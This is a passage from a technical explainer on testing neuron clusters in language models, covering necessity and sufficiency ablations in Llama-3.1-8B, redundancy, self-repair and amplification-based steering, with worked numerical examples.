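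Comparing a circuit with random ones removes some of the uncertainty. Shi and colleagues found that the John and Mary circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But none of the four circuits they tested from trained models, including this one, performed equivalently to the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* uses a control closer to the ones for neuron clusters. An earlier set of 79 heads fell 0.28 short of the intact model's score of 0.55 on one kind of label, while a random set of about the same size from the same layers fell 0.65 short.

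### From ten million prompts to candidate clusters

All the circuits above start from a task that a researcher chose. Shilov and colleagues instead first look for clusters, then test whether each is necessary and sufficient for any of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions. Half of their ten million prompts came from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus the targeted prompts mentioned earlier.

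They calculated attribution scores only at the prompt's last token, where the model makes its prediction. As a check, they looked at 28 neurons, all in one layer, that earlier researchers had linked to arithmetic by a different method. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores included between 61% and 93% of the relevant ones, depending on the type of problem.

Shilov and colleagues' graph links neurons that are in the top five for their layer on many of the same prompts. The strength of each link is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count of shared prompts exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose two neurons are each in the top five on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance they would share about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they share 500, the z-score is about 155. The graph includes a link only if the neurons share at least five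 prompts and the z-score is at least 8.

The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities. Its resolution setting, γ, determines how strongly neurons must be linked to belong together. Two groups merge only if the average link between their members, counting absent links as zero, exceeds γ. The pair with a z-score of 155 could therefore form a cluster at γ = 128 but not at γ = 256. Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six settings from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results, keeping clusters of up to 128 neurons. They left out the last two layers, where influence seemed to be spread over more neurons.

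They also set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which were in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts. These neurons belong to no cluster and stay active in every test. Without this exception, the sufficiency test would remove neurons that seem necessary for a wide range of predictions, and most clusters would probably fail for that reason alone.

### Three tests for each cluster and prompt

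Shilov and colleagues test each cluster on new prompts, using only those on which at least one of its neurons is in the top five for its layer. Let S be a set of layers that contain neurons from the cluster, and p the intact model's probabilities for the next token. All three tests use zero ablation at the last token and measure the KL divergence from p:

necessity = KL(p, prediction after removing the cluster's neurons in S)

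sufficiency = KL(p, prediction after removing all neurons in S except the cluster and the always-on neurons)

layer necessity = KL(p, prediction after removing all neurons in S except the always-on neurons)

A cluster passes on a prompt if its necessity and layer necessity are at least 0.7 and its sufficiency is at most 0.2. Sufficiency measures damage, so lower is better. If the intact model is certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means that token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%. With KL divergence, unlike with faithfulness based on a logit difference, a cluster can also fail by making the model much more confident than usual when it is kept alone.

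Layer necessity is required because some layers hardly affect a given prediction. If removing every neuron in S leaves the prediction unchanged, even an empty cluster would count as sufficient. The necessity test rules out many of these cases, but not all, since removing a cluster from unimportant layers usually does nothing. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the layers outside S contribute 4 to the logit difference in favour of the right word. Within S, the cluster adds 5 and the other neurons subtract 5. Removing the cluster changes the prediction, so the cluster passes the necessity test, even though removing every neuron in S would leave the prediction unchanged.

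| Neurons left in S (invented example) | Logit difference | Probability of the right word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 98.2% | 0 |
| All except the cluster | −1 | 26.9% | 1.21 |
| Only the cluster | 9 | 99.99% | 0.07 |
| None | 4 | 98.2% | 0 |

The cluster passes the necessity and sufficiency tests, but it only cancels out its neighbours, and the model would make the same prediction without any of the neurons in S. The layer necessity is therefore 0, so the cluster correctly fails overall. Arora and colleagues' faithfulness formula has the same safeguard implicitly, because its denominator is the effect of removing everything, which would be zero in this example and leave the score undefined.

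### The "an" cluster

The cluster that favours words starting with a vowel after "an" gives the clearest result. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the cluster passed, 99.7% ended in the article "an". Shilov and colleagues then examined its six neurons in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14 on the 8,000 "an" prompts described earlier.

| Removed from the six layers | Number of neurons removed | Median KL divergence | Average change in the probability of the preferred next word |
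|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster | 6 | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Everything except the cluster and four always-on neurons | 86,006 | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Everything except the four always-on neurons | 86,012 | 3.15 | 0.38 |

The last two rows differ by only six neurons. The model predicts almost normally when it keeps them, despite losing nearly everything else in the six layers, but its predictions are badly disrupted when they are removed too. This is strong evidence that, on these prompts, most of what the six layers contribute at the last token comes through the cluster. Removing the cluster hardly changed the predictions for a minority of prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", where the next word is predictable anyway.

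Strangely, removing six neurons does more harm than removing 86,012 that include those six. Part of the gap comes from the scale of KL divergence. If the intact model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 4.99 would leave that word with a probability of 0.7%, and 3.15 would leave it with 4.3%. Both are nearly total losses, and the average changes in probability, 0.42 and 0.38, are much closer together.

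Shilov and colleagues don't test what causes the rest of the gap, so any explanation is conjecture. One possibility is cancellation, as in the invented example above. Other neurons in the six layers may raise the probability of words that suit the meaning of the sentence, whatever their first letter, and the cluster may normally outweigh their effect. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a higher probability than "crucial". Without the cluster, it gives "crucial" the higher probability, which fits the meaning but not the article. If the researcher removes the other neurons too, the push towards "crucial" may disappear.

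Alternatively, zeroing the cluster's neurons in layers 2 and 5 may give the remaining neurons in later layers an input they would never normally receive, and their response may make the prediction worse. Removing those later neurons as well would prevent this. Replacing the six activations with natural values from prompts ending in "a", instead of zeroing them, could separate the two explanations. If the extra damage remained and consisted mainly of predictions of words starting with a consonant, cancellation would be the more likely cause.

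Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two of their circuits, including the one for John and Mary, where removing the whole model did less harm than removing the circuit. This happened only when they replaced activations with ones from a slightly altered sentence, not under zero ablation. Shilov and colleagues used zero ablation, so the two cases may have different causes.

### How many predictions the clusters cover

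Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as "explained" if at least one cluster passes all three tests on it in at least one layer. They also report stricter versions, in which a single cluster must pass in several layers at once or contain fewer neurons.

| Largest cluster allowed | Layers in which one cluster must pass together | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
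| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

The small drop from 10.3% to 8.7% shows that most of the coverage doesn't depend on isolated layers. Most of the clusters do fairly simple jobs. Shilov and colleagues had a language model label 5,281 of them, and 42.3% completed common phrases such as "each other". Only 2.9% of the clusters handled grammar, but they accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the labelled clusters covered, since a cluster for "an" applies to far more sentences than one for a particular phrase. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, accounted for 2.9% of these prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

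#### The shuffled baseline

Thousands of clusters of influential neurons will pass on some prompts even if the grouping is arbitrary. To measure how often, Shilov and colleagues took the clusters that had explained at least one prompt and randomly swapped neurons between them within each layer. Every shuffled cluster kept its size and layers, and every neuron appeared in as many clusters as before. A claim about grouping needs this kind of control, which the six random neurons in the "an" experiment did not provide.

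They ran the comparison on a smaller scale, with clusters from one million prompts. The original clusters explained 9.94% of 852,263 new prompts, and the shuffled ones explained 2.91%. The grouping therefore matters a great deal, although influential neurons grouped arbitrarily still achieve more than a quarter of the original coverage. This may be because one neuron can sometimes produce most of a cluster's effect, as Shilov and colleagues found when they tested every subset of the "an" cluster. The comparison also left out the targeted prompts, so they can't account for most of the coverage.

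Clusters built from activation alone explained 2.5% to 2.7% of the prompts, slightly less than the shuffled clusters. Those built from gradients alone explained 6.3%. Strong joint activation is therefore a poor guide to which neurons jointly determine a prediction. Lange and colleagues had already seen signs of this in small networks.

The baseline uses the one-layer criterion, so it doesn't show how much of the 8.7% for four layers or the 3.3% for twelve would remain after shuffling. Arbitrary clusters would probably meet those criteria less often.

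### What "explained" means

A prompt counts as explained if a cluster can replace the other feed-forward neurons of certain layers at the last token. All other layers and all attention heads run normally. In the weakest case, the cluster replaces the other neurons of only one of the 32 layers. The 10.3% figure is therefore not the share of predictions whose causes Shilov and colleagues have found, and they describe these explanations as partial.

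The distinction is especially important for complex tasks. One cluster of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 is necessary and sufficient for completing "799 = 17 x" with "47". These neurons may multiply and divide, or the earlier layers, which are left intact, may do part of the calculation and the cluster may only turn the result into a number. To test this, one could extend S to earlier layers and see how many neurons outside the cluster the model then needs.

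#### Many chances to pass

The choice of S also makes a pass weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had chosen the cluster and its layers in advance. Shilov and colleagues test every subspan of a cluster's list of layers and count the prompt as a pass if any subspan passes. If a subspan is an unbroken run of that list, a cluster with neurons in six layers has 21 chances on each prompt, and one with neurons in 15 layers has 120. Most prompts also have several candidate clusters, which adds more chances.

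Shuffled clusters have the same layers, and therefore the same number of subspans, so the baseline already reflects much of this advantage. This makes the overall difference between 9.94% and 2.91% credible, but it doesn't show which individual passes are genuine. Different subspans may also pass on different prompts, so the "same" cluster may explain two prompts through different neurons. It would be better to fix the neurons and layers first and then test them on new prompts, as Shilov and colleagues did for "an". Doing the same for a random sample of clusters would show how typical that result is.

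#### What zero ablation requires of a cluster

Zero ablation has a further problem that applies particularly to sufficiency tests, because the replacement value helps determine what the cluster has to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built by hand to calculate what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. A circuit needs this connection under zero ablation but not under resampling, because the resampled values contain the same positions. In trained models, *Circuit Compositions* (2024) similarly found that mean and zero ablation led to noticeably different circuits, even when the zero-ablation circuits were highly faithful.

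Zero ablation is a defensible choice for the "an" cluster. All the test prompts end in "an", and the cluster presumably does much the same thing on each of them. Replacing its activations with their averages over these prompts would have preserved its usual effect and could have made the cluster look unnecessary. Averages over ordinary text would avoid this problem. They would also preserve the usual activity of the other neurons in the sufficiency test, which zeroing destroys. Passing with both kinds of replacement would be more convincing than passing only with zeros.

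#### Earlier tokens

All the interventions happen at the last token, so the neurons that the sufficiency test removes there are still active at every earlier token, and attention heads can carry their results to the last token. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 when the model reads them, and others may combine them at the equals sign. Shilov and colleagues note that their method would miss the link between the two groups.

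The six neurons for "an" are therefore sufficient only in a narrow sense. Before they act, the rest of the model may already have used the earlier words to narrow the next word to something like "essential" or "crucial". The six neurons add the preference for a word that fits the article. Removing the other neurons in the same six layers at every token would be a much harder test and would probably require a larger cluster, because the model would also have to process the earlier words without them.

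## Redundancy: when neurons can replace one another

If ablating a cluster barely changes a model's behaviour, the cluster may contribute nothing, or it may be redundant, meaning that other neurons can support the behaviour without it. Ablating one cluster at a time gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show that a cluster is idle. In the invented example at the start, the number cluster looked idle only because a second set of neurons in the same layer duplicated it.

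### An example with two neurons

Suppose a model's performance on a task ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on two neurons, a and b. The table shows how much performance three possible networks lose.

| Network | Loss without a | Loss without b | Loss without both | Interaction | Shapley value of each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1/2 |
| The task requires both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
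| Each neuron adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The interaction is the part of the joint loss that the separate losses don't predict:

interaction = loss(a and b) − loss(a) − loss(b)

A positive interaction suggests redundancy, and a negative one suggests that the neurons depend on each other. The same calculation works if a and b are whole clusters. In the clothing network, for example, one pair of sub-modules had an interaction of +11.1 points, because ablating both together did more than twice the total damage of ablating each alone.

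The last column shows a popular way of sharing out credit, which Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, adapted from game theory. Imagine ablating every neuron and then restoring them one at a time in a random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average rise in performance when it returns:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [V(Sᵢ and i) − V(Sᵢ)]

Here Sᵢ is the set of neurons restored before neuron i, and V is the network's performance with only the listed neurons active. If either of two neurons is enough for the task, neuron a adds 1 when restored first and 0 when restored second. If the task requires both, these values are swapped. Neuron a's average contribution is 1/2 in both cases.

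The Shapley value gives equal credit to neurons that are interchangeable in every subset, and the credits must add up to the performance of the whole network. In all three networks, a and b are interchangeable and the total is 1, so each neuron must get 1/2. Similarly, each of 100 interchangeable neurons would get 1/100, whether the task needed just one of them, no matter which, or all 100.

Comparing a neuron's Shapley value with the loss from ablating it alone shows whether other neurons can replace it or depend on it, which the Shapley value doesn't show by itself. If the Shapley value is 1/2, a single-ablation loss of 0 means the neuron has a substitute, while a loss of 1 means its partners are useless without it.

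### Every subset of the "an" cluster

Shilov and colleagues ran a complete version of this test on the six neurons that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". They ablated every other feed-forward neuron in the same six layers, except the always-on ones, and then tried all 64 subsets of the cluster on 100 prompts. Each neuron is in a different layer, so the layer number identifies it.

| Cluster neurons kept | Mean KL divergence from the intact model |
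|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron produces most of the cluster's effect when the other five neurons are ablated, but ablating it alone changes almost nothing. A researcher who ablated the six neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

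Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions to the same outcome. No neuron has to change its activity when another is removed. Suppose a model is choosing between two words. Without the cluster, it would favour the wrong word by a logit difference of 4, and each of six neurons adds 2 in favour of the right one.

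| Neurons removed (invented example) | Logit difference | Probability of the right word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 99.97% | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| 5 | −2 | 11.9% | 2.12 |
| 6 | −4 | 1.8% | 4.01 |

Each removal lowers the logit difference by exactly 2, so the neurons don't interact by that measure. By KL divergence, they look highly redundant, because the model starts with far more support for the right word than it needs. The real cluster may work like this, or its neurons may affect one another across layers. Repeating the experiment and measuring the logit difference between words that start with vowels and words that start with consonants would help distinguish these two possibilities.

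The choice of prompts also favoured a clear result. Shilov and colleagues used only prompts on which the cluster had already passed their tests, which guaranteed a low KL divergence with all six neurons and a high one with none. The cluster is more likely to fail the sufficiency test on prompts where it barely supports the right prediction, so this selection would tend to exclude the prompts on which losing one neuron might matter most. The cluster may therefore tolerate the loss of one neuron less well on "an" prompts in general. Its tolerance may also differ in the intact model, where the other neurons in the six layers are active.

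In the cluster that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, one of the seven neurons has no substitute among the others. Removing this neuron, which is in layer 23, raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the intact model were certain of the next word, this increase would correspond to the word's probability falling from about 95% to less than 0.1%. The copying might also require some of the other six neurons. Both clusters pass the same necessity test, so passing it doesn't show how the work is divided among a cluster's neurons.

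### Self-repair

Redundancy can also take the form of self-repair. When a researcher ablates an earlier part of a network, later parts change their output and partly make up for the loss. This happens within a single run from input to prediction, without any retraining.

When Wang and colleagues ablated the main heads in the John and Mary task, "backup" heads copied the right name more strongly. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three main heads from the same circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' separate effects.

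To measure self-repair, researchers compare two effects of an ablation. The total effect is the ordinary one, in which later components are free to respond. The direct effect is the change that would occur if every other component kept its original output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

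If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout during training caused this redundancy, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that it can occur without dropout. They ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

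Some of this came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading token's score but lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda explain this second process with an example. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

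#### Single heads and neurons

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in every model family they tested, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, though, it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

One cause was rescaling. Before the output stage, a language model divides the sum of its components' outputs by a measure of that sum's size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor shrinks by about 2% and the right token's logit was 10, the logit gains about 0.2 from rescaling alone. On average, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. How often the divisor shrinks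 also depends on the ablation method. On the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model had its largest direct effect, the divisor shrank every time under zero ablation and 91% of the time under resampling.

They also traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons in the last feed-forward layer. These neurons usually opposed the head's contribution, and did so less after the head was ablated. In Llama-7B, the single neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt, so a search for one fixed backup cluster would miss most of this repair. For a head in the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

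#### A reaction, or opposition that was already there?

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much self-repair comes from opposition between layers that is present before any ablation. On ordinary text, in five of seven model families, what a layer added to the running total tended to point partly against what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Layers also adjusted this correction when the researchers changed the strength of the previous layer's output, so ablating a layer removes some of the next layer's correction. This can't be the only cause of self-repair, because GPT-2 models show self-repair but not this pattern.

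Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether later neurons switch on when a signal disappears or respond in proportion to its strength. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to several values between their activation on a statement and their activation on a matching statement of the opposite kind. They described each value by a dose λ, which is 1 for the natural activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for a complete swap. For most of the later units they examined, the contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

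contribution = own + γλ

Here own and γ are constants for each unit. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 at the midpoint and +4 after a complete swap. The unit responds to the core neurons in the same way throughout, but a researcher who compared only the intact and swapped models might think that it had switched on to restore the answer.

Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a switch for these units. But Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", and tested only one task, so other self-repair could work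 differently.

Their scale also suggests why self-repair looks so erratic. Suppose the neuron from the earlier worked example takes the value 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Replacing its activation with the mean, 5, is a dose of 0 for both. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −5 on a true statement and +5 on a false one, because zero is on the same side of the mean as 4 but five times as far from it. Zero ablation therefore reverses the signal on true statements and exaggerates it on false ones, and later neurons would respond in opposite ways. The straight line holds only between −1 and 1, so it can't predict the size of these responses.

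Self-repair makes ablation less reliable but not useless. McGrath et al. and Rushing & Nanda both found that compensation is usually partial, so ablating an important component still tends to have some effect. Rushing & Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, and these would stand out even if self-repair hid much of their effect. But compensation could cause a cluster that would otherwise narrowly pass a necessity test to fail it.

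### How to detect redundancy, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is joint ablation, which means removing two or more candidates together and calculating the interaction. Testing all 4,950 pairs of 100 clusters is manageable, but the 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B form about 3.7 billion pairs. Testing pairs can also miss wider redundancy, because if any one of three clusters is enough, removing any two has no effect.

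Gong and colleagues reduce the computation needed by first choosing one set of components and then looking for its backups. They measure how much ablating each candidate changes the output, both in the intact model and after removing the chosen set. A backup is a candidate whose effect is larger after the removal. In the network where either neuron is enough, removing b has no effect in the intact model but changes the output by 1 once a is gone. Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on each component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

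Their method requires two measurements per candidate plus two shared ones, for a total of 284 for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small. Given one of the eight known backup heads and one other head, it ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method was detecting backups for particular heads and not general fragility. It was less successful across twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, where its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a direct measurement of how much each head compensated. The researcher also has to know which components to remove first.

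#### Freezing later components

Another remedy is to hold later components at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that they can't compensate. This takes only one extra run to record those outputs. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation step. When Gong and colleagues did this, their method separated the backup heads from the others even better, so rescaling by the normalisation step had not produced the original result.

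Freezing everything is too strict a test for most clusters, because an early cluster may affect the answer only by changing what later layers do. Freezing those layers would reduce its measured effect to zero. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

Freezing only the suspected backups is more informative. After ablating the three main heads, Gong and colleagues held the eight known backup heads at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is how much those heads' response had been contributing. Freezing the eight heads that the researchers' own method ranked highest lowered the logit difference by 0.90, while freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide margin of error.

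#### Sampling subsets

A complete test must cover every subset of a cluster, and n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. That is 64 for the "an" cluster but about 4.4 trillion for the 42-neuron multiplication cluster. Researchers can test a random sample instead, but it may miss the few combinations that matter, as Wang and colleagues' random subsets of the John and Mary circuit did. A search that always removes the neuron whose loss does the most damage can also fail, because when no single removal does any damage, there is no basis for choosing the first neuron.

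Shapley values can also be estimated from random orders. In a face-classification network with 2,976 channels, Ghorbani and Zou needed around 100,000 samples per channel with plain random sampling, where each sample is one measured change in performance. They cut this to fewer than 10,000 for most channels by concentrating on those whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. They saved about as much again by assuming that a channel adds nothing when so many others are missing that the network no longer works.

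The estimates identified channels that matter. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 channels, removing the 20 with the highest estimated values lowered accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random ones made no difference. But a researcher would still need to ablate those 20 one at a time to find out which have substitutes.

A small cluster of n neurons can be checked with far fewer tests, only 2n, by removing each neuron on its own and then keeping each one while removing the rest. If either of two neurons is enough, the behaviour survives every test. If the task requires both, the behaviour is lost in every test. With four neurons, the check can fail to identify one that does nothing. Suppose that any two of the first three are enough and the fourth is idle. The behaviour survives when any one neuron is removed and is lost when only one is kept, so the idle neuron looks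 the same as the others. Removing two at a time would identify it, because the behaviour survives only if the idle neuron is one of the two removed.

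## Amplification: strengthening a cluster and predicting the result

Ablating a cluster can have little effect if other parts of the model can replace it. Amplifying the cluster may still reveal what it does, because the extra signal adds to whatever those parts already supply. Amplification also allows a more specific prediction. Researchers who ablate a cluster for French usually predict only that the model's French will get worse, which many kinds of damage would cause. If they amplify it instead, they can predict that the model will shift towards French, which general damage is much less likely to cause.

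### Ways of changing a cluster's activity

A researcher can scale a cluster's activations by a chosen factor, add the same constant to each, or fix each at one value, high or low, on every input. Reversing the sign is the same as scaling by −1. The table shows how each change affects a neuron with activations of 0, 1 and 4 on three inputs.

| Intervention | Natural value 0 | Natural value 1 | Natural value 4 |
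|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Adding 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Fixing at 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reversing the sign | 0 | −1 | −4 |

Scaling has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero, so doubling the dormant cluster in the invented example at the start would never show that the cluster can control the verb. Fixing a neuron's activation at 8 amplifies the neuron but also ablates it, because its activation no longer varies with the input. Comparing the result with mean ablation helps separate the two effects.

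In many language models, activations can also be negative. Suppose a neuron has a negative outgoing weight, so an activation of −2 supports "are". Doubling the activation to −4 strengthens that support, but adding 3 raises the activation to 1, which makes the neuron suppress "are".

A single multiplier can also have opposing effects if the cluster contains both neurons that promote a behaviour and neurons that suppress it. In this invented example, the promoting neuron adds its activation to the score for "are", and the suppressing neuron subtracts its own.

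| Sentence | Promoter | Suppressor | Natural effect on "are" | Both doubled | Promoter doubled, suppressor zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | +1 | +2 | +6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 | +4 |

Doubling the whole cluster raises the score for "are" on sentence A and lowers it by the same amount on sentence B, so the average change is zero. Treating the two neurons separately raises the score on both sentences.

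### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve shows how behaviour changes with the strength of the intervention:

response(s) = M(model with the cluster at strength s) − M(intact model)

Here s is the factor, the added constant or the fixed value. If a cluster controls a behaviour, the response should grow with s over some range. Beyond that range the output often breaks down, so a test at a single strength can miss a real effect if that strength is too low or too high.

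A good report gives results for several strengths and chooses the best one on different data from the final test. It also includes:

- matched controls that receive an equally large push
- the effects on unrelated tasks at the same strength
- a measure of output quality, such as the perplexity of the generated text under the intact model

If a researcher doesn't measure the quality of the answers, a model that answers "Paris" to every question could count as successfully steered towards France.

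### Modules in a reinforcement-learning agent

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) tested modules in small networks that guide an agent around a grid. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards it receives for reaching a goal. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

Soligo and colleagues encouraged modules to form during training. They gave every neuron a position, penalised connections more heavily the longer they were, and moved neurons around to shorten the important connections. They also removed the weakest weights. To find the modules, they then:

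1. Applied the Louvain algorithm, a community-detection method, to the graph of weights between neurons.
2. Applied it to a second graph, which linked neurons with correlated activations.
3. Merged adjacent modules from the first graph for as long as this raised the sum of two scores. One was the modules' average isolation, and the other was the agreement between the two groupings.

A module's isolation is the total size of the weights inside it divided by the total size of all weights attached to its neurons.

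The interventions changed weights instead of activations. "Negative saturation" set all of a module's parameters to −50 to disable it, and "negation" reversed their signs. The table shows results over 10,000 episodes for a network that navigates a three-dimensional grid with moving obstacles. The return is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. It was 0.77 before any intervention.

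| Axis the module controls | Share of moves along it, intact | After saturation | After negation | Return after saturation | Return after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward/backward | 36.1% | 6.3% | 83.7% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Left/right | 42.6% | 6.2% | 97.0% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Up/down | 21.3% | 6.0% | 89.6% | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Saturating a module made the agent avoid moving along that module's axis, while negating it made the agent move along the axis almost constantly, but in the wrong direction. With the left/right module negated, only 0.01% of left and right moves reached the goal. Soligo and colleagues report that the return fell by an average of 73% under negation and 36% under saturation, although their saturation figures for the individual modules average about 40%.

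This is good evidence that each module deals with one axis, since general damage is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. The saturation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a module includes the connections into the "left" and "right" outputs, weights of −50 there could suppress those moves whatever the rest of the module computes. Soligo and colleagues also don't report a comparison with random sets of weights.

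Negation also needs care, because its effect depends on the number of layers. In a linear chain, reversing the sign of the weights in three successive layers reverses the sign of the output, but doing so in two or four layers leaves the output unchanged. These networks have three layers of weights and are not linear, so the reversal is only approximate. In a less strongly regularised network for a different task, negation did less harm than saturation. The return fell from 0.99 to 0.57 and 0.49 when the researchers negated its two modules, and to 0.40 and 0.16 when they saturated them.

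Disabling one module raised the share of episodes that ended in failure (including running out of time) from 23% to between 47% and 60%. Soligo and colleagues argue that the other modules' decisions stayed intact, because the proportion of actions that ended in failure did not rise. But an agent that can't reach its goal takes many more steps per episode, which lowers the failure rate per action.

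### Groups of learned features

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ablated and amplified sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. These features are learned directions rather than neurons, so strengthening one changes many units at once.

For each prompt, Deng and colleagues kept the features that were among the five most active in their layer at any token. They linked features in adjacent layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt, and removed features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The connected groups that remained were their candidate components. They then chose components by hand to represent a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of".

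Researchers steered the model by ablating (zeroing) the component for a concept in the prompt and amplifying the component for a different concept. To amplify a component, they raised each of its features by a fraction of that feature's highest recorded activation. They called this fraction the steering strength. When they asked for the capital of China, ablated the China component and amplified the Nigeria component, the model answered "Abuja".

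| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about ten countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating eleven words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming eight verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These are the shares of cases in which the model gave the predicted new answer. In some of the failures, Deng and colleagues tried to make the model give the past tense of "sink" instead of that of "break" or "hide", but it produced "sought" and "slid". They suggest that the supposed "sink" component may represent words beginning with "s". An ablation could easily have missed this, because losing information about either "sink" or words beginning with "s" might stop the model from answering "sank".

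The strength of the push mattered enormously, as these success rates show:

| Steering strength | Changing the country | Changing the fact about a country | Changing the word | Changing the language of translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 17% | 75% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 96% | 60% | 51% | 35% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 67% | 9% | 94% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 93% | 0% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 15% | 83% | 0% | 48% |
| 1.00 | 18% | 63% | 3% | 2% |

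From the results at a strength of 0.40, a researcher would conclude that the language components control the output almost perfectly and the word components don't control it at all. The curves also show that amplification succeeds at more than one strength. But Deng and colleagues chose the best strength using the same cases they report, so the headline success rates are somewhat optimistic.

Setting a component's amplification strength to zero tests how much that amplification contributes to the result. When Deng and colleagues tried to change both the word and the language without amplifying the new word, success was only 1%, so the combined result depended on the word component. For verbs, success was 16% without amplifying the new verb and 19% with it, so the verb component contributed little.

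Amplifying only the most influential feature of each country component gave 83%, 83% and 75%, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for the whole components. This supports grouping, but the comparison is fair only if the amplification strength was tuned separately for the single features, because the same setting produces a larger total change when applied to a group. Random groups of equally active features would be a better control.

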